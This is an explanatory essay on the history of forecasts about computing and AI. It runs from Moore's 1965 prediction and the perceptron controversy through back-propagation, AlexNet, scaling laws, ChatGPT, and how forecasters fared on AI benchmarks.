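In 1965, Moore calculated that the cost per component was lowest when a circuit held 50 components. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he had drawn a line through just five points for the years 1959 to 1964, which showed the number of components roughly doubling every year. Starting from one component in 1959, annual doubling gives $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ by 1975, close to Moore's prediction of 65,000 for that year.

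Five data points are not much support for a ten-year forecast, but Moore also checked whether anything would prevent the trend from continuing. Manufacturers could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, which allows 250,000 in a square inch, so 65,000 would fit in about a quarter of one. He argued that such a chip would not overheat and that producing more working chips required no fundamental research, since "only the engineering effort is needed". He was arguing that there was a measurable gap to close but no missing discovery. Lawrence had made a similar claim about his accelerators in 1933, but Moore had a much smaller gap to close and knew of a method for closing it.

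The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the number of components between 1965 and 1975, where Moore had expected ten. The number therefore rose about five-hundredfold, and his forecast for 1975 was about double the actual figure. In 1975 he slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years. Chip companies later treated the trend as a target, which makes its continued success harder to interpret, but they were not yet doing so when he made his original forecast.

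### Home computers and the computer utility

In the same article, Moore predicted that integrated circuits would lead to "home computers—or at least terminals connected to a central computer", automatic controls for cars, and portable communications equipment. He gave no separate evidence for these products. He expected circuits to become cheap and reliable, and assumed people would find uses for them.

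His figures would have allowed a rough estimate of when home computers would arrive. A cost that falls tenfold in five years halves about every 1.5 years. Take a computer that rented for $4,000 a month in 1965, and suppose that households would pay the equivalent of $20. The price must fall by a factor of 200, so the wait is

$$t = 1.5 \times \log_2(200) \approx 11.5\ \text{years},$$

which gives a date around the end of 1976. The Apple II, one of the first home computers to sell in large numbers, came out in 1977. The match is partly luck, and it is easy to choose $20 when one already knows the answer. Keyboards, screens and power supplies did not become cheaper as fast as transistors either. But the estimate does not depend heavily on the guess. If households would pay $100 the wait is about eight years, and if they would pay only $5 it is about fourteen and a half. When a price is falling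 exponentially, even a large mistake about what people will pay moves the date by only a few years.

It was harder to predict what form cheap computing would take. In the 1960s many experts expected people to share large central machines through terminals, the alternative that Moore mentioned. Manley Irwin, an economist at the US Federal Communications Commission, wrote in 1966 that within a decade data centres would sell computing power to the public much as companies sell electricity. *History of Computer Communications* records that General Electric expected 75 per cent of all computers to support this kind of sharing by 1970, and that *Business Week* forecast a market of $2.5 billion within five years, up from $20 million in 1968.

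Unlike Hartree, these forecasters expected ordinary people to want computing. But they assumed that computers would remain large and expensive, so people could afford them only by sharing the cost. Once an entire processor fitted on a chip, in the early 1970s, a household could buy a small computer outright instead of sharing a large one. Companies did eventually sell computing from central data centres on a vast scale, but by then most of their customers connected with computers of their own.

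## Neural networks from the perceptron to 2012

Cheap computing also revived neural networks, which most AI researchers had abandoned. A neural network is a system of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer has written. Engineers built such machines in the late 1950s and the field lost most of its support in the 1960s, but in 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest. Dafoe attributes the delay to the cost of computing, but for much of the period researchers also had no good way to train a network with more than one adjustable layer.

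### How a perceptron learns

Each unit in a network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights and adds up the results. It produces a 1 if the total reaches a threshold $\theta$, and a 0 otherwise:

$$o = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sum_i w_i v_i \geq \theta, \qquad o = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Here $v_i$ are the inputs and $w_i$ are the weights. The network learns by changing its weights. In 1960 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt published a rule for doing this in his machine, the perceptron, which Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, sets out as

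$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(t - o)\,v_i,$$

where $t$ is the correct answer and $\eta$ sets the size of each correction.

Suppose a unit has weights of 0.2 and 0.4 and a threshold of 0.5, and should output 1 when only its first input is on. The total is 0.2, so it wrongly outputs 0. With $\eta = 0.4$, the rule adds $0.4 \times (1 - 0) \times 1 = 0.4$ to the first weight and leaves the second unchanged because the second input was off. The total for the same example is now 0.6, so the unit correctly outputs 1.

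Rosenblatt proved that if some set of weights can perform a task, the perceptron learning rule will find one after a finite number of corrections. The proof does not apply when no such weights exist.

His Mark I perceptron, built at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, had 400 light sensors wired at random to 512 "association units", which fed eight output units. Only the connections to the output units could change. The strength of each of these connections, its weight, was set by an electrical control that a motor turned. The machine filled a room, and Olazaran points out that one built this way with thousands of weights, let alone millions, would have been impractically large.

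### The claims of 1958

The US Office of Naval Research, which funded the perceptron, announced it at a press conference in Washington in July 1958. No perceptron existed yet, so Rosenblatt simulated one on an IBM 704 computer. The program learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of a field, and was correct 97 times in 100. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Its headline on 13 July was "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*.

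The experiment was much more modest than the press coverage suggested. A perceptron compared images by how much they overlapped on its sensors, so it could separate left from right without recognising a square. If Rosenblatt had scattered squares and triangles of similar size across the field, the perceptron could not have told them apart. He complained in 1962 that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", although he himself had written that the perceptron could have original ideas.

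Rosenblatt was more careful in his technical work. His 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems, including how to separate a figure from its background and how to train the earlier connections in a network. Olazaran shows that Rosenblatt described most of the perceptron's weaknesses before his critics published their full case, although some later histories blame his exaggerations for the field's collapse.

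### What Minsky and Papert proved

Those critics were Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT, whose book *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969. The simplest example of the limitation they studied is exclusive-or, a function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on and 0 when both or neither are. A single unit would need weights that satisfy

$$w_1 \geq \theta, \qquad w_2 \geq \theta, \qquad 0 < \theta, \qquad w_1 + w_2 < \theta.$$

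The first two conditions give $w_1 + w_2 \geq 2\theta$, which is more than $\theta$ because $\theta$ is positive. This contradicts the last condition, so no weights will work, however long the unit trains.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This "hidden" unit comes on only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of $-2$. The inputs also connect directly to the output, with weights of 1, and the output's threshold is 0.5. With one input on, the total is 1 and the output is 1. With both on, the total is $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$ and the output is 0. Researchers already knew this. J. K. Hawkins had used exclusive-or in a 1961 review to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks.

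Minsky and Papert proved more general results about large images. They assumed that each association unit should take input from only a small part of the image, since otherwise the perceptron would not really be combining local information. A perceptron can decide whether the number of dark points is odd or even only if at least one unit takes input from every point. To decide whether a figure is in one piece, it needs some units that take input from more and more points as the image grows. Ordinary computer programs can do both tasks easily.

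David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied that people are also bad at these tasks. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. This is a fair answer if the aim is to model human vision, but it does not make the perceptron more useful.

The theorems did not show that networks with more adjustable layers were useless. Such networks could clearly represent more functions, but how to train them was an open problem. Against adding layers, Minsky and Papert offered only their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem.

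### How the field came to look closed

Two of the three main American groups researching neural networks had left the field years before *Perceptrons* appeared, though the book is usually said to have ended the research. Minsky encouraged that account, telling an interviewer in 1981 that several thousand papers had appeared before the book and that it "put a stop to those".

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had its own learning rule and spent years looking for one that would work with several layers. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried" before giving up. The original rule was more successful in telecommunications, where engineers used it to cancel echoes on telephone lines and in modems. Marcian Hoff, the student who invented the rule with Widrow, left for Intel and became known for inventing the microprocessor.

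The Stanford Research Institute's neural network project ran out of money in 1966. Its researchers had failed to solve the same training problem, and they moved to symbolic AI, in which programmers write rules for manipulating symbols. They hired one of Minsky's former students to teach them the programming language LISP and then built a mobile robot called Shakey.

Rosenblatt continued his research but could not raise money for a large machine before he died in a sailing accident in 1971. The Navy's research office made only small grants, and the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, which made large ones, preferred symbolic AI. Minsky and Papert had wanted to influence these funding decisions. Papert later acknowledged "some hostility" behind their book, and said they had thought neural network research was a waste of money and effort.

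In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) concludes that the controversy closed for social reasons. Symbolic AI had the funding, the computers and the leading laboratories, so people read a proof about single-layer perceptrons as a verdict on every neural network. Olazaran also says that researchers rewrote the official history of the controversy after neural networks revived in the late 1980s. Papert (1988) complained that the standard version had cast him in a fairy tale.

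Olazaran is convincing about the gap between what the theorems proved and what people concluded from them, but his general theory is harder to accept. He holds that a position's technical superiority results from the closing of a controversy and cannot cause it. Yet his own interviews show that Widrow's group and the Stanford Research Institute's had tried and failed to train multilayer networks before they left the field. They therefore had a good technical reason to leave, whatever ARPA preferred.

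Another view is that computers in the 1960s were too weak for neural networks to succeed, whoever won the argument. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Navy's research office, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt "lived in the wrong period" and that a large machine would have been pointless. A reader commenting on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that a machine with separate circuits for every connection would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon, whereas a conventional computer saves silicon by reusing one small processor.

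Weak computers put large networks out of reach, but they don't explain why nobody in these groups found the training method. Training a network on exclusive-or takes so little arithmetic that any computer of 1969 could have done it. The field lacked both the training method and sufficient computing power, and gaining only one would probably not have been enough.

### The Lighthill report

Symbolic AI soon had funding trouble of its own. In the early 1970s the head of Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge expert on fluid dynamics with no background in AI, to survey the field. John McCarthy wrote in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the council wanted help deciding which funding requests to support. Lighthill presented his report, *Artificial Intelligence*, as a lay person's view after two months of reading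 and talking to researchers. The council published it, with comments from four other scientists, in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill divided the field into advanced automation, computer studies of the brain and nervous system, and robotics. He thought automation would succeed only if it stayed close to engineering, and brain studies only if they stayed close to psychology and neurobiology. He saw no separate future for robotics and wanted the other two areas to absorb it. British funding for AI fell after the report, and robotics suffered most. American agencies then cut robotics too, including the Shakey project. The British government reversed its policy in the early 1980s, launching the Alvey programme in response to a large Japanese computing programme.

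The Lighthill report was not mainly an attack on neural networks, although popular histories often place it in the same "AI winter" as *Perceptrons*. Olazaran notes that Lighthill gave brain-related computing as much attention as symbolic AI, and that work on neural networks stayed relatively strong in Europe during the 1970s. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the winter metaphor itself is misleading, because AI is a bundle of techniques that kept developing when funding was low, and because "winter" suggests that downturns must recur like seasons.

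### Back-propagation

Back-propagation is the training method that the groups of the 1960s had been looking for. When a network with hidden units gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell which of the earlier weights caused the error. Back-propagation works backwards from the output, calculating how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. This requires units whose output varies smoothly, because the output of a unit that jumps from 0 to 1 doesn't show whether a small change in a weight has helped.

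A chain of two weights is enough to show the calculation. An input $x$ produces a hidden value $h = w_1 x$, which produces an output $y = w_2 h$. If the error is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(y - t)^2$, then

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_2} = (y - t)\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial w_1} = (y - t)\,w_2\,x.$$

The second expression contains $w_2$ because the first weight affects the output only through the second. Suppose $x = 1$, $t = 1$, $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 0.4$. The output is 0.2, and the derivatives are $-0.4$ for $w_2$ and $-0.32$ for $w_1$. Subtracting half of each derivative from its weight gives $w_2 = 0.6$ and $w_1 = 0.66$, which raises the output to about 0.4. In a real network, each unit's response curve adds another factor to the derivatives. One backward pass finds the corrections for all the weights, so nobody has to test them one by one.

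Back-propagation is an example of multiple discovery. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates its invention to 1963 and its reinventions to 1976 and 1988, though the best-known version, by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, appeared in 1986. Back-propagation generalises Widrow and Hoff's rule, which already measured how far a unit's total was from the right answer before the threshold turned that total into a 0 or a 1, and so supplied the smooth error that back-propagation needs.

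### Data, graphics processors and training techniques

Back-propagation brought many researchers back to neural networks, but more than twenty years passed before networks with many layers became the leading method in computer vision. Three enabling conditions were still missing in 1990.

Researchers had too few labelled examples. A network with many weights can memorise a small set of pictures without learning anything that applies to new ones. From 2007, Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues built ImageNet, a collection of photographs from the internet that they paid online workers to label. An annual contest that began in 2010 gave entrants about 1.2 million of these pictures in a thousand categories. ImageNet depended on digital cameras, the web and a market for small online jobs, which vision researchers had done little to create.

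They also needed cheap parallel computing. A layer of a thousand units, each receiving a thousand inputs, requires a million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. An ordinary processor is badly suited to this because it handles only a few instructions at a time and often has to wait for data from memory. Graphics processors, which manufacturers had developed for video games, do many simple calculations at once. Hooker illustrates the difference with two experiments. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another team solved the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

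Finally, deep networks were hard to train. The usual S-shaped response curve has a slope of at most one quarter, and back-propagation multiplies these slopes together. After ten layers, the slopes alone shrink the correction by a factor of at least

$$4^{10} \approx 1{,}000{,}000,$$

so the earliest weights barely change. Rectified linear units avoid this by passing positive totals through unchanged, which gives a slope of one. Another technique, dropout, switches off randomly chosen units during training, so that the network cannot rely on a few units that have memorised particular examples.

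Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, combined these pieces in AlexNet, their entry in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Its first layers were convolutional, meaning they applied the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. A detector that learned to find an edge in one corner could therefore find it anywhere, which Rosenblatt's machine could not do. Later layers combined these local features to choose a category. The team used rectified units and dropout, and enlarged the training set with shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures. They trained the network with back-propagation on graphics cards sold for gaming, and split it between cards because one lacked the memory to hold it.

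AlexNet won by a wide margin over a runner-up that used hand-designed image features. Expert opinion then changed quickly, and within a few years most computer vision researchers were using deep networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) calls AlexNet the tipping point at which deep learning took off on graphics processors.

### Moravec's forecast

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had argued since the 1970s that machine intelligence was waiting for hardware. In a 1998 article he estimated how much was needed by starting with the retina, the part of the nervous system that researchers could best compare with a computer program. He reckoned that it processes about ten images a second, each with a million points, and that a program needs about a hundred instructions for each point. That makes

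$$10 \times 10^6 \times 100 = 10^9$$

instructions a second, or 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied by that figure and got 100 million MIPS.

According to Moravec, AI programs had run on about 1 MIPS for decades because, as computing got cheaper, researchers gave each person a machine instead of buying bigger ones. The power available to a program began to grow only around 1990 and reached about 500 MIPS by 1998. To match the brain, it still had to grow 200,000-fold, which is between 17 and 18 doublings. He expected cheap computers to reach that level in the 2020s, which implies a doubling roughly every eighteen months. A decade earlier, in his book *Mind Children*, he had used a lower estimate of the brain's power and expected a supercomputer to match it by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030.

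Terrence Sejnowski, a neural network researcher, made a similar forecast in 1987, which Olazaran quotes. He estimated that simulating the brain's activity would take at least $10^{15}$ operations a second, about 100,000 times what the largest general-purpose computer could do. The cost of computing had been falling tenfold every five years, so he expected that much power to cost $3 million around 2015. He doubted that existing technology could achieve this and suggested that optical computers might be necessary, but ordinary silicon chips did it by about 2015.

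Both men treated the shortage of computing power as something they could measure, and they predicted the growth of computing power well. It is less clear what their figures imply about intelligence. Computers passed Moravec's 1,000 MIPS around the end of the 1990s, but programs still could not recognise everyday objects reliably. One reason is that he estimated the computing power needed to run a visual system that already works, whereas a neural network must first learn by processing a huge number of examples many times. AlexNet needed far more computing power to train than to label a picture.

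### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that failed for decades. General-purpose computers improved so quickly that companies had little reason to design anything else. Engineers built some specialised AI machines in the 1980s, but most suited logic programs, and the few neural network chips had no consumer market to fund improvements. Symbolic AI researchers also had convenient languages, LISP and Prolog, while neural network researchers had to write much of their software from scratch.

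Her account is strongest for the years after 1986, when the training method was well known but large networks were still impractical. It is weaker for the earlier period because she counts back-propagation as available from 1963, although Widrow's group was looking for such a rule in those years and did not find it.

The claim is also difficult to test, as Hooker acknowledges, because nobody can try an idea on hardware that does not exist. Neural networks are unusual in that nearly the same idea failed on one kind of machine and later succeeded on another. Capsule networks, a newer design for computer vision, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips most AI researchers use, so it is hard to tell whether the hardware is holding them back or the design is worse.

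"Lottery" also suggests more luck than there was. Neural network researchers had argued since the early 1980s that they needed parallel hardware, and several groups tried graphics processors between 2004 and 2010. This supports Dafoe's view that once computing is cheap enough, somebody will try. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence hardware as well as adapt to it, and advises them to write algorithms for chips not yet widely available. Influencing hardware is easier for a well-funded field. Hooker puts the cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million, which Rosenblatt's successors could not have raised.

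### What was available in 1990

Most of the ideas behind AlexNet existed by 1990, but most of the resources did not.

| Part of the 2012 system | Position in 1990 |
|---|---|
| Back-propagation | Well known since 1986 |
| Convolutional layers | Introduced by 1982, and trained with back-propagation in 1989 |
| Rectified units | Known, but not standard in trained networks |
| Dropout | Not yet invented |
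| A million labelled photographs | No such collection |
| Cheap, programmable graphics processors | Not available |
| Shared software for neural networks | Very little |

A researcher in 1990 could have estimated when much larger networks would become affordable, even though nobody could train them yet. If the cost of computing falls tenfold every five years, as Sejnowski assumed, it falls by a factor of about 25,000 in 22 years. At that rate, a training run that took a week in 2012 would have taken roughly 480 years on equipment of the same price in 1990.

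They could not have known it would succeed. A larger network might have memorised its examples, or its early layers might have failed to learn, and both problems occurred until people found ways to reduce them. Evidence from the 1960s even suggested that scale would not help, because Minsky and Papert had observed that perceptrons usually did well on very simple problems but got rapidly worse as the problems became harder. Some researchers in 1990 correctly believed that bigger networks would work, but they had no measurements showing that accuracy rose steadily with size. Such evidence began to accumulate only when graphics processors made deeper networks practical, and results on ImageNet improved in 2011, 2012 and 2015 as researchers added layers.

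## Language models and generative AI

Language models are neural networks trained on a task that looks almost trivial, predicting the next word of a text. They are the basis of most generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, pictures or computer code. By 2020 researchers had clear evidence that these models got steadily better as they got bigger. The models wrote fluently more than two years before most of the public noticed.

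### Shannon's guessing game

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory at Bell Laboratories, studied how predictable English is in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, and gave the correct letter after each mistake. In one passage, the person guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly, counting spaces as letters. Most mistakes came at the start of a word or syllable, where more continuations were possible.

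He measured predictability by entropy, the average uncertainty about the next letter. If the possible letters have probabilities $p_j$, the uncertainty in bits is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j.$$

If all 26 letters were equally likely, English would have an entropy of 4.7 bits per letter. Knowing how common each letter is reduces this to 4.14, and also knowing the previous letter reduces it to 3.56. Shannon ran experiments with people who could see the previous hundred letters, and estimated from them that the entropy of English is roughly one bit per letter, the uncertainty of a coin toss.

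Shannon needed human guessers because he had no frequency tables for sequences of more than three letters. Tables for longer sequences soon become impossible to compile. With 27 symbols there are $27^{10}$, or about 200 trillion, sequences of ten, and even an enormous library contains only a small fraction of them. A predictor that relies on counting therefore has no basis for predicting what follows most long passages.

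A neural network avoids this problem by learning weights that apply to many similar passages. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training reduces the loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. This is Shannon's measure in different units, so no model's loss can fall below the entropy of the text. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, a later study, estimated the entropy of English at below 1.1 bits per character, which the best language models of the time had yet to reach.

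Next-word prediction also removed the need for people to label examples, as they had for ImageNet, because the right answer is already in the text as the next word.

### The transformer

Until 2017, most neural language models processed text one word at a time and kept a running summary of the earlier words. They tended to lose early details, and graphics processors could not speed them up much because each step depended on the result of the previous one.

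Researchers at Google introduced the transformer that year. It uses a calculation called attention, which lets each position in a text draw directly on every earlier position. The network calculates three lists of numbers for each token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to $i$, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values:

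$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j.$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key lists. If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0 in the comparison, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In the sentence "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", a trained network can give "trophy" a large weight when processing "it".

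During training, a transformer can make predictions for all positions in a passage at once. This suits graphics processors very well, so researchers could train much larger models in the same time.

### Why few people expected fluent general text

Noam Chomsky gave linguists an argument against statistical models of language in 1957, when he pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, although neither had ever appeared in English. He concluded that the probability of a sentence has little to do with whether it is grammatical. This argument works against a model that only counts sequences, but a network can learn that adjectives usually come before nouns and apply this to words it has never seen together.

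Experience also supported the sceptics. Programs that predicted each word from the previous two or three could produce phrases that sounded right, but their paragraphs were meaningless. Researchers who wanted a useful system built a separate one for each task, such as translation or answering questions, and trained it on examples of that task.

Predicting text well enough might require many other abilities. A model that has to predict what follows "17 × 24 =" will do better if it can multiply, and one that has to continue a legal judgment will do better if it can follow the reasoning. But a network could also lower its loss by memorising common phrases, and nobody could say in advance how much it would improve that way before it needed other abilities.

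### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss depends on the size of the model, the amount of text and the computing power used in training. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary) on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When they had enough data and chose the best model size for each budget, the loss followed

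$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}, \qquad C_c \approx 3.1 \times 10^8.$$

$C$ is the computing used in training, measured in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a whole day.

With one petaflop-day of computing, the formula gives a loss of $(3.1 \times 10^8)^{0.05} \approx 2.66$. Using a thousand times as much computing multiplies the loss by $1000^{-0.05} \approx 0.71$, reducing it to 1.88. The typical probability the model assigns to the correct token then rises from $e^{-2.66}$, or 7 per cent, to 15 per cent. Halving the loss would take $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much computing.

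Progress on these terms is expensive but predictable. Kaplan and colleagues found that the relationship held over eight orders of magnitude in computing, and that changing the shape of the network made little difference. They saw no sign of the trend flattening, though they knew it had to before the loss reached zero. Later researchers added a constant to represent the minimum loss. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) explains that these researchers interpret the constant as the entropy of natural text, which Shannon had tried to measure.

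The law has held up better than the advice Kaplan's team drew from it, which was to spend most of any extra computing on a larger model. With ten times the computing, their formula calls for a model about 5.4 times larger but only 1.9 times as much training text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind redid the calculation, using a formula that *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes, and concluded that model size and training text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Many of the largest models of the time had therefore been trained on too little text.

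Power laws of this kind still fit new models. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found them again for next-token prediction over the budgets it tested. But the exponents differ between experiments, and nobody has derived them from a general theory. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating a scaling law as "a local empirical model" rather than a universal theorem.

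Scaling laws let researchers measure how far a language model was from a target loss, but not how far it was from abilities people wanted, such as writing a working program or passing an exam, because nobody knew what loss those abilities required. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) called this combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities paradoxical, and argued that the predictability encourages companies to build such models while the unpredictability makes the consequences hard to foresee.

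Some of the surprise comes from simple arithmetic. The loss is an average over all tokens, and few of them involve any particular skill. Many tasks also require a long series of correct steps. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, it completes twenty steps with probability $p^{20}$:

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting twenty right |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
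| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

Someone who watched only the right-hand column would see a model fail for years and then suddenly succeed. With the left-hand column, they might have predicted the success, but in 2020 they would have had to guess which steps a task involved and how quickly each would improve.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

OpenAI released GPT-3 to selected developers in June 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as the largest model in Kaplan's experiments. It could translate, answer questions or write simple programs after seeing a few examples in its input, without further training.

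People in the field reacted strongly to GPT-3 but disagreed about what it meant. Developers posted demonstrations in which it turned plain descriptions into working web pages. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that July that the hype was "way too much" and that the model made silly mistakes. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, long-standing critics of neural networks, published a list of its failures at everyday physical and social reasoning, and argued that it had no idea what it was talking about. Few people outside technology companies and universities ever used it.

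The architecture, data and computing power needed to generate fluent general text were in place by mid-2020. Public opinion changed only after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

The model behind ChatGPT was better than the original GPT-3, but this was probably not the main reason for ChatGPT's success. Jan Leike, who worked on it at OpenAI, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year before ChatGPT's release.

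- Instruction tuning made the model do what people asked. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so a question might produce a list of further questions, as on an exam paper. OpenAI's staff trained later versions on answers that people had written and on people's rankings of the model's own answers. In January 2022 they reported that people preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion.
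- A chat window let anyone use it. Earlier users had to write a prompt that the model would continue in a useful way, and often a program to send it.
- ChatGPT was free. Developers also got a much lower price soon afterwards. In mid-2022 OpenAI charged 6 cents per thousand tokens for its largest GPT-3 model, and in March 2023 it charged 0.2 cents for the model used in ChatGPT.

It is hard to say how much each of these contributed. Instruction tuning alone cannot explain the timing, because developers had been able to use tuned models since January 2022 without much public excitement. A chat window on an untuned GPT-3 would probably have disappointed people. Companies' willingness to release models also mattered, since Google had announced the conversational model LaMDA in 2021 but had not opened it to the general public.

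Judged by public attention, language models arrived in late 2022, but most of the technical surprise had come in 2020. The enabling conditions that arrived between those dates cost little compared with training the model. A company could have met them earlier if it had known how much people would like the result.

### A contest on four benchmarks

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to judge than most old predictions about computers, because some forecasters wrote down numbers and dates. They usually predicted scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions that researchers use to compare models.

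In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June 2022 and in the three years after that. Each benchmark had a prize fund of $5,000.

| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
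|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from school mathematics competitions | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Recognising pictures altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best score on MATH was 6.9 per cent when the contest began, and Steinhardt was surprised that forecasters expected more than 50 per cent by 2025. Models reached that level three years early. The results for both MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90 per cent ranges. Progress on the altered pictures was slower than they expected.

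Google happened to publish the MATH result, for a model called Minerva, on the last day of the contest. The model raised the best score from about 7 per cent to 50 per cent, so if the contest had ended a day earlier, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. But the timing does not fully explain their error. Steinhardt had also paid a respected forecasting group, Samotsvety, to predict the score for 2026, and 50 per cent was towards the upper end of its expectations even for that year.

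Forecasters did better the following year. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) reported a best score of 69.6 per cent on MATH, near the middle of the range he had published in advance. Forecasters on the website Metaculus did about as well as he did, while Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were again far too low. He had listed the improvements he expected and what each would add, so he could check his reasoning as well as his answer. Most of the improvements happened, but he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more text.

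One commenter pointed out that a version of GPT-4 that could run its own programs had scored 84.3 per cent soon after the deadline. Another replied that the rules excluded calculators. Whether forecasters were right about "mathematics" can depend on a rule like this.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran a larger exercise with 169 people from June to October 2022. About half were superforecasters, who had excellent records on other subjects, and half were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. They argued in writing and revised their forecasts. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

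Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened with AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

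The Olympiad is the leading competition for school students. As with Fermi's ten per cent, one unlikely event does not show that a low estimate was bad. Four such events are stronger evidence, but they all depended on language models improving quickly, so anyone who was wrong about that was likely to be wrong about all four.

The gold medal was also a noisier measure of ability than it seemed. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. None of the five was harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than anything AI had solved. With a slightly different set of problems, the same models could both have missed gold.

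The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. A general dislike of bold predictions therefore cannot explain their low forecasts for AI. Hydrogen plants, like nuclear reactors, are large projects that somebody has to finance and build one at a time. The forecasters seem to have underestimated how much slower that is than training a new model.

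The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in overall accuracy between superforecasters and experts. Individual members of both groups also failed to beat a program that extended the existing trend, partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly.

### Where forecasters were right or too optimistic

In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored 69 forecasts on a wider range of questions. Overall, the forecasts were neither too high nor too low, but they underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. Prieto warned against making too much of these results because some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that rarely run AI, and most of the forecasts came due before ChatGPT's release or very soon after it.

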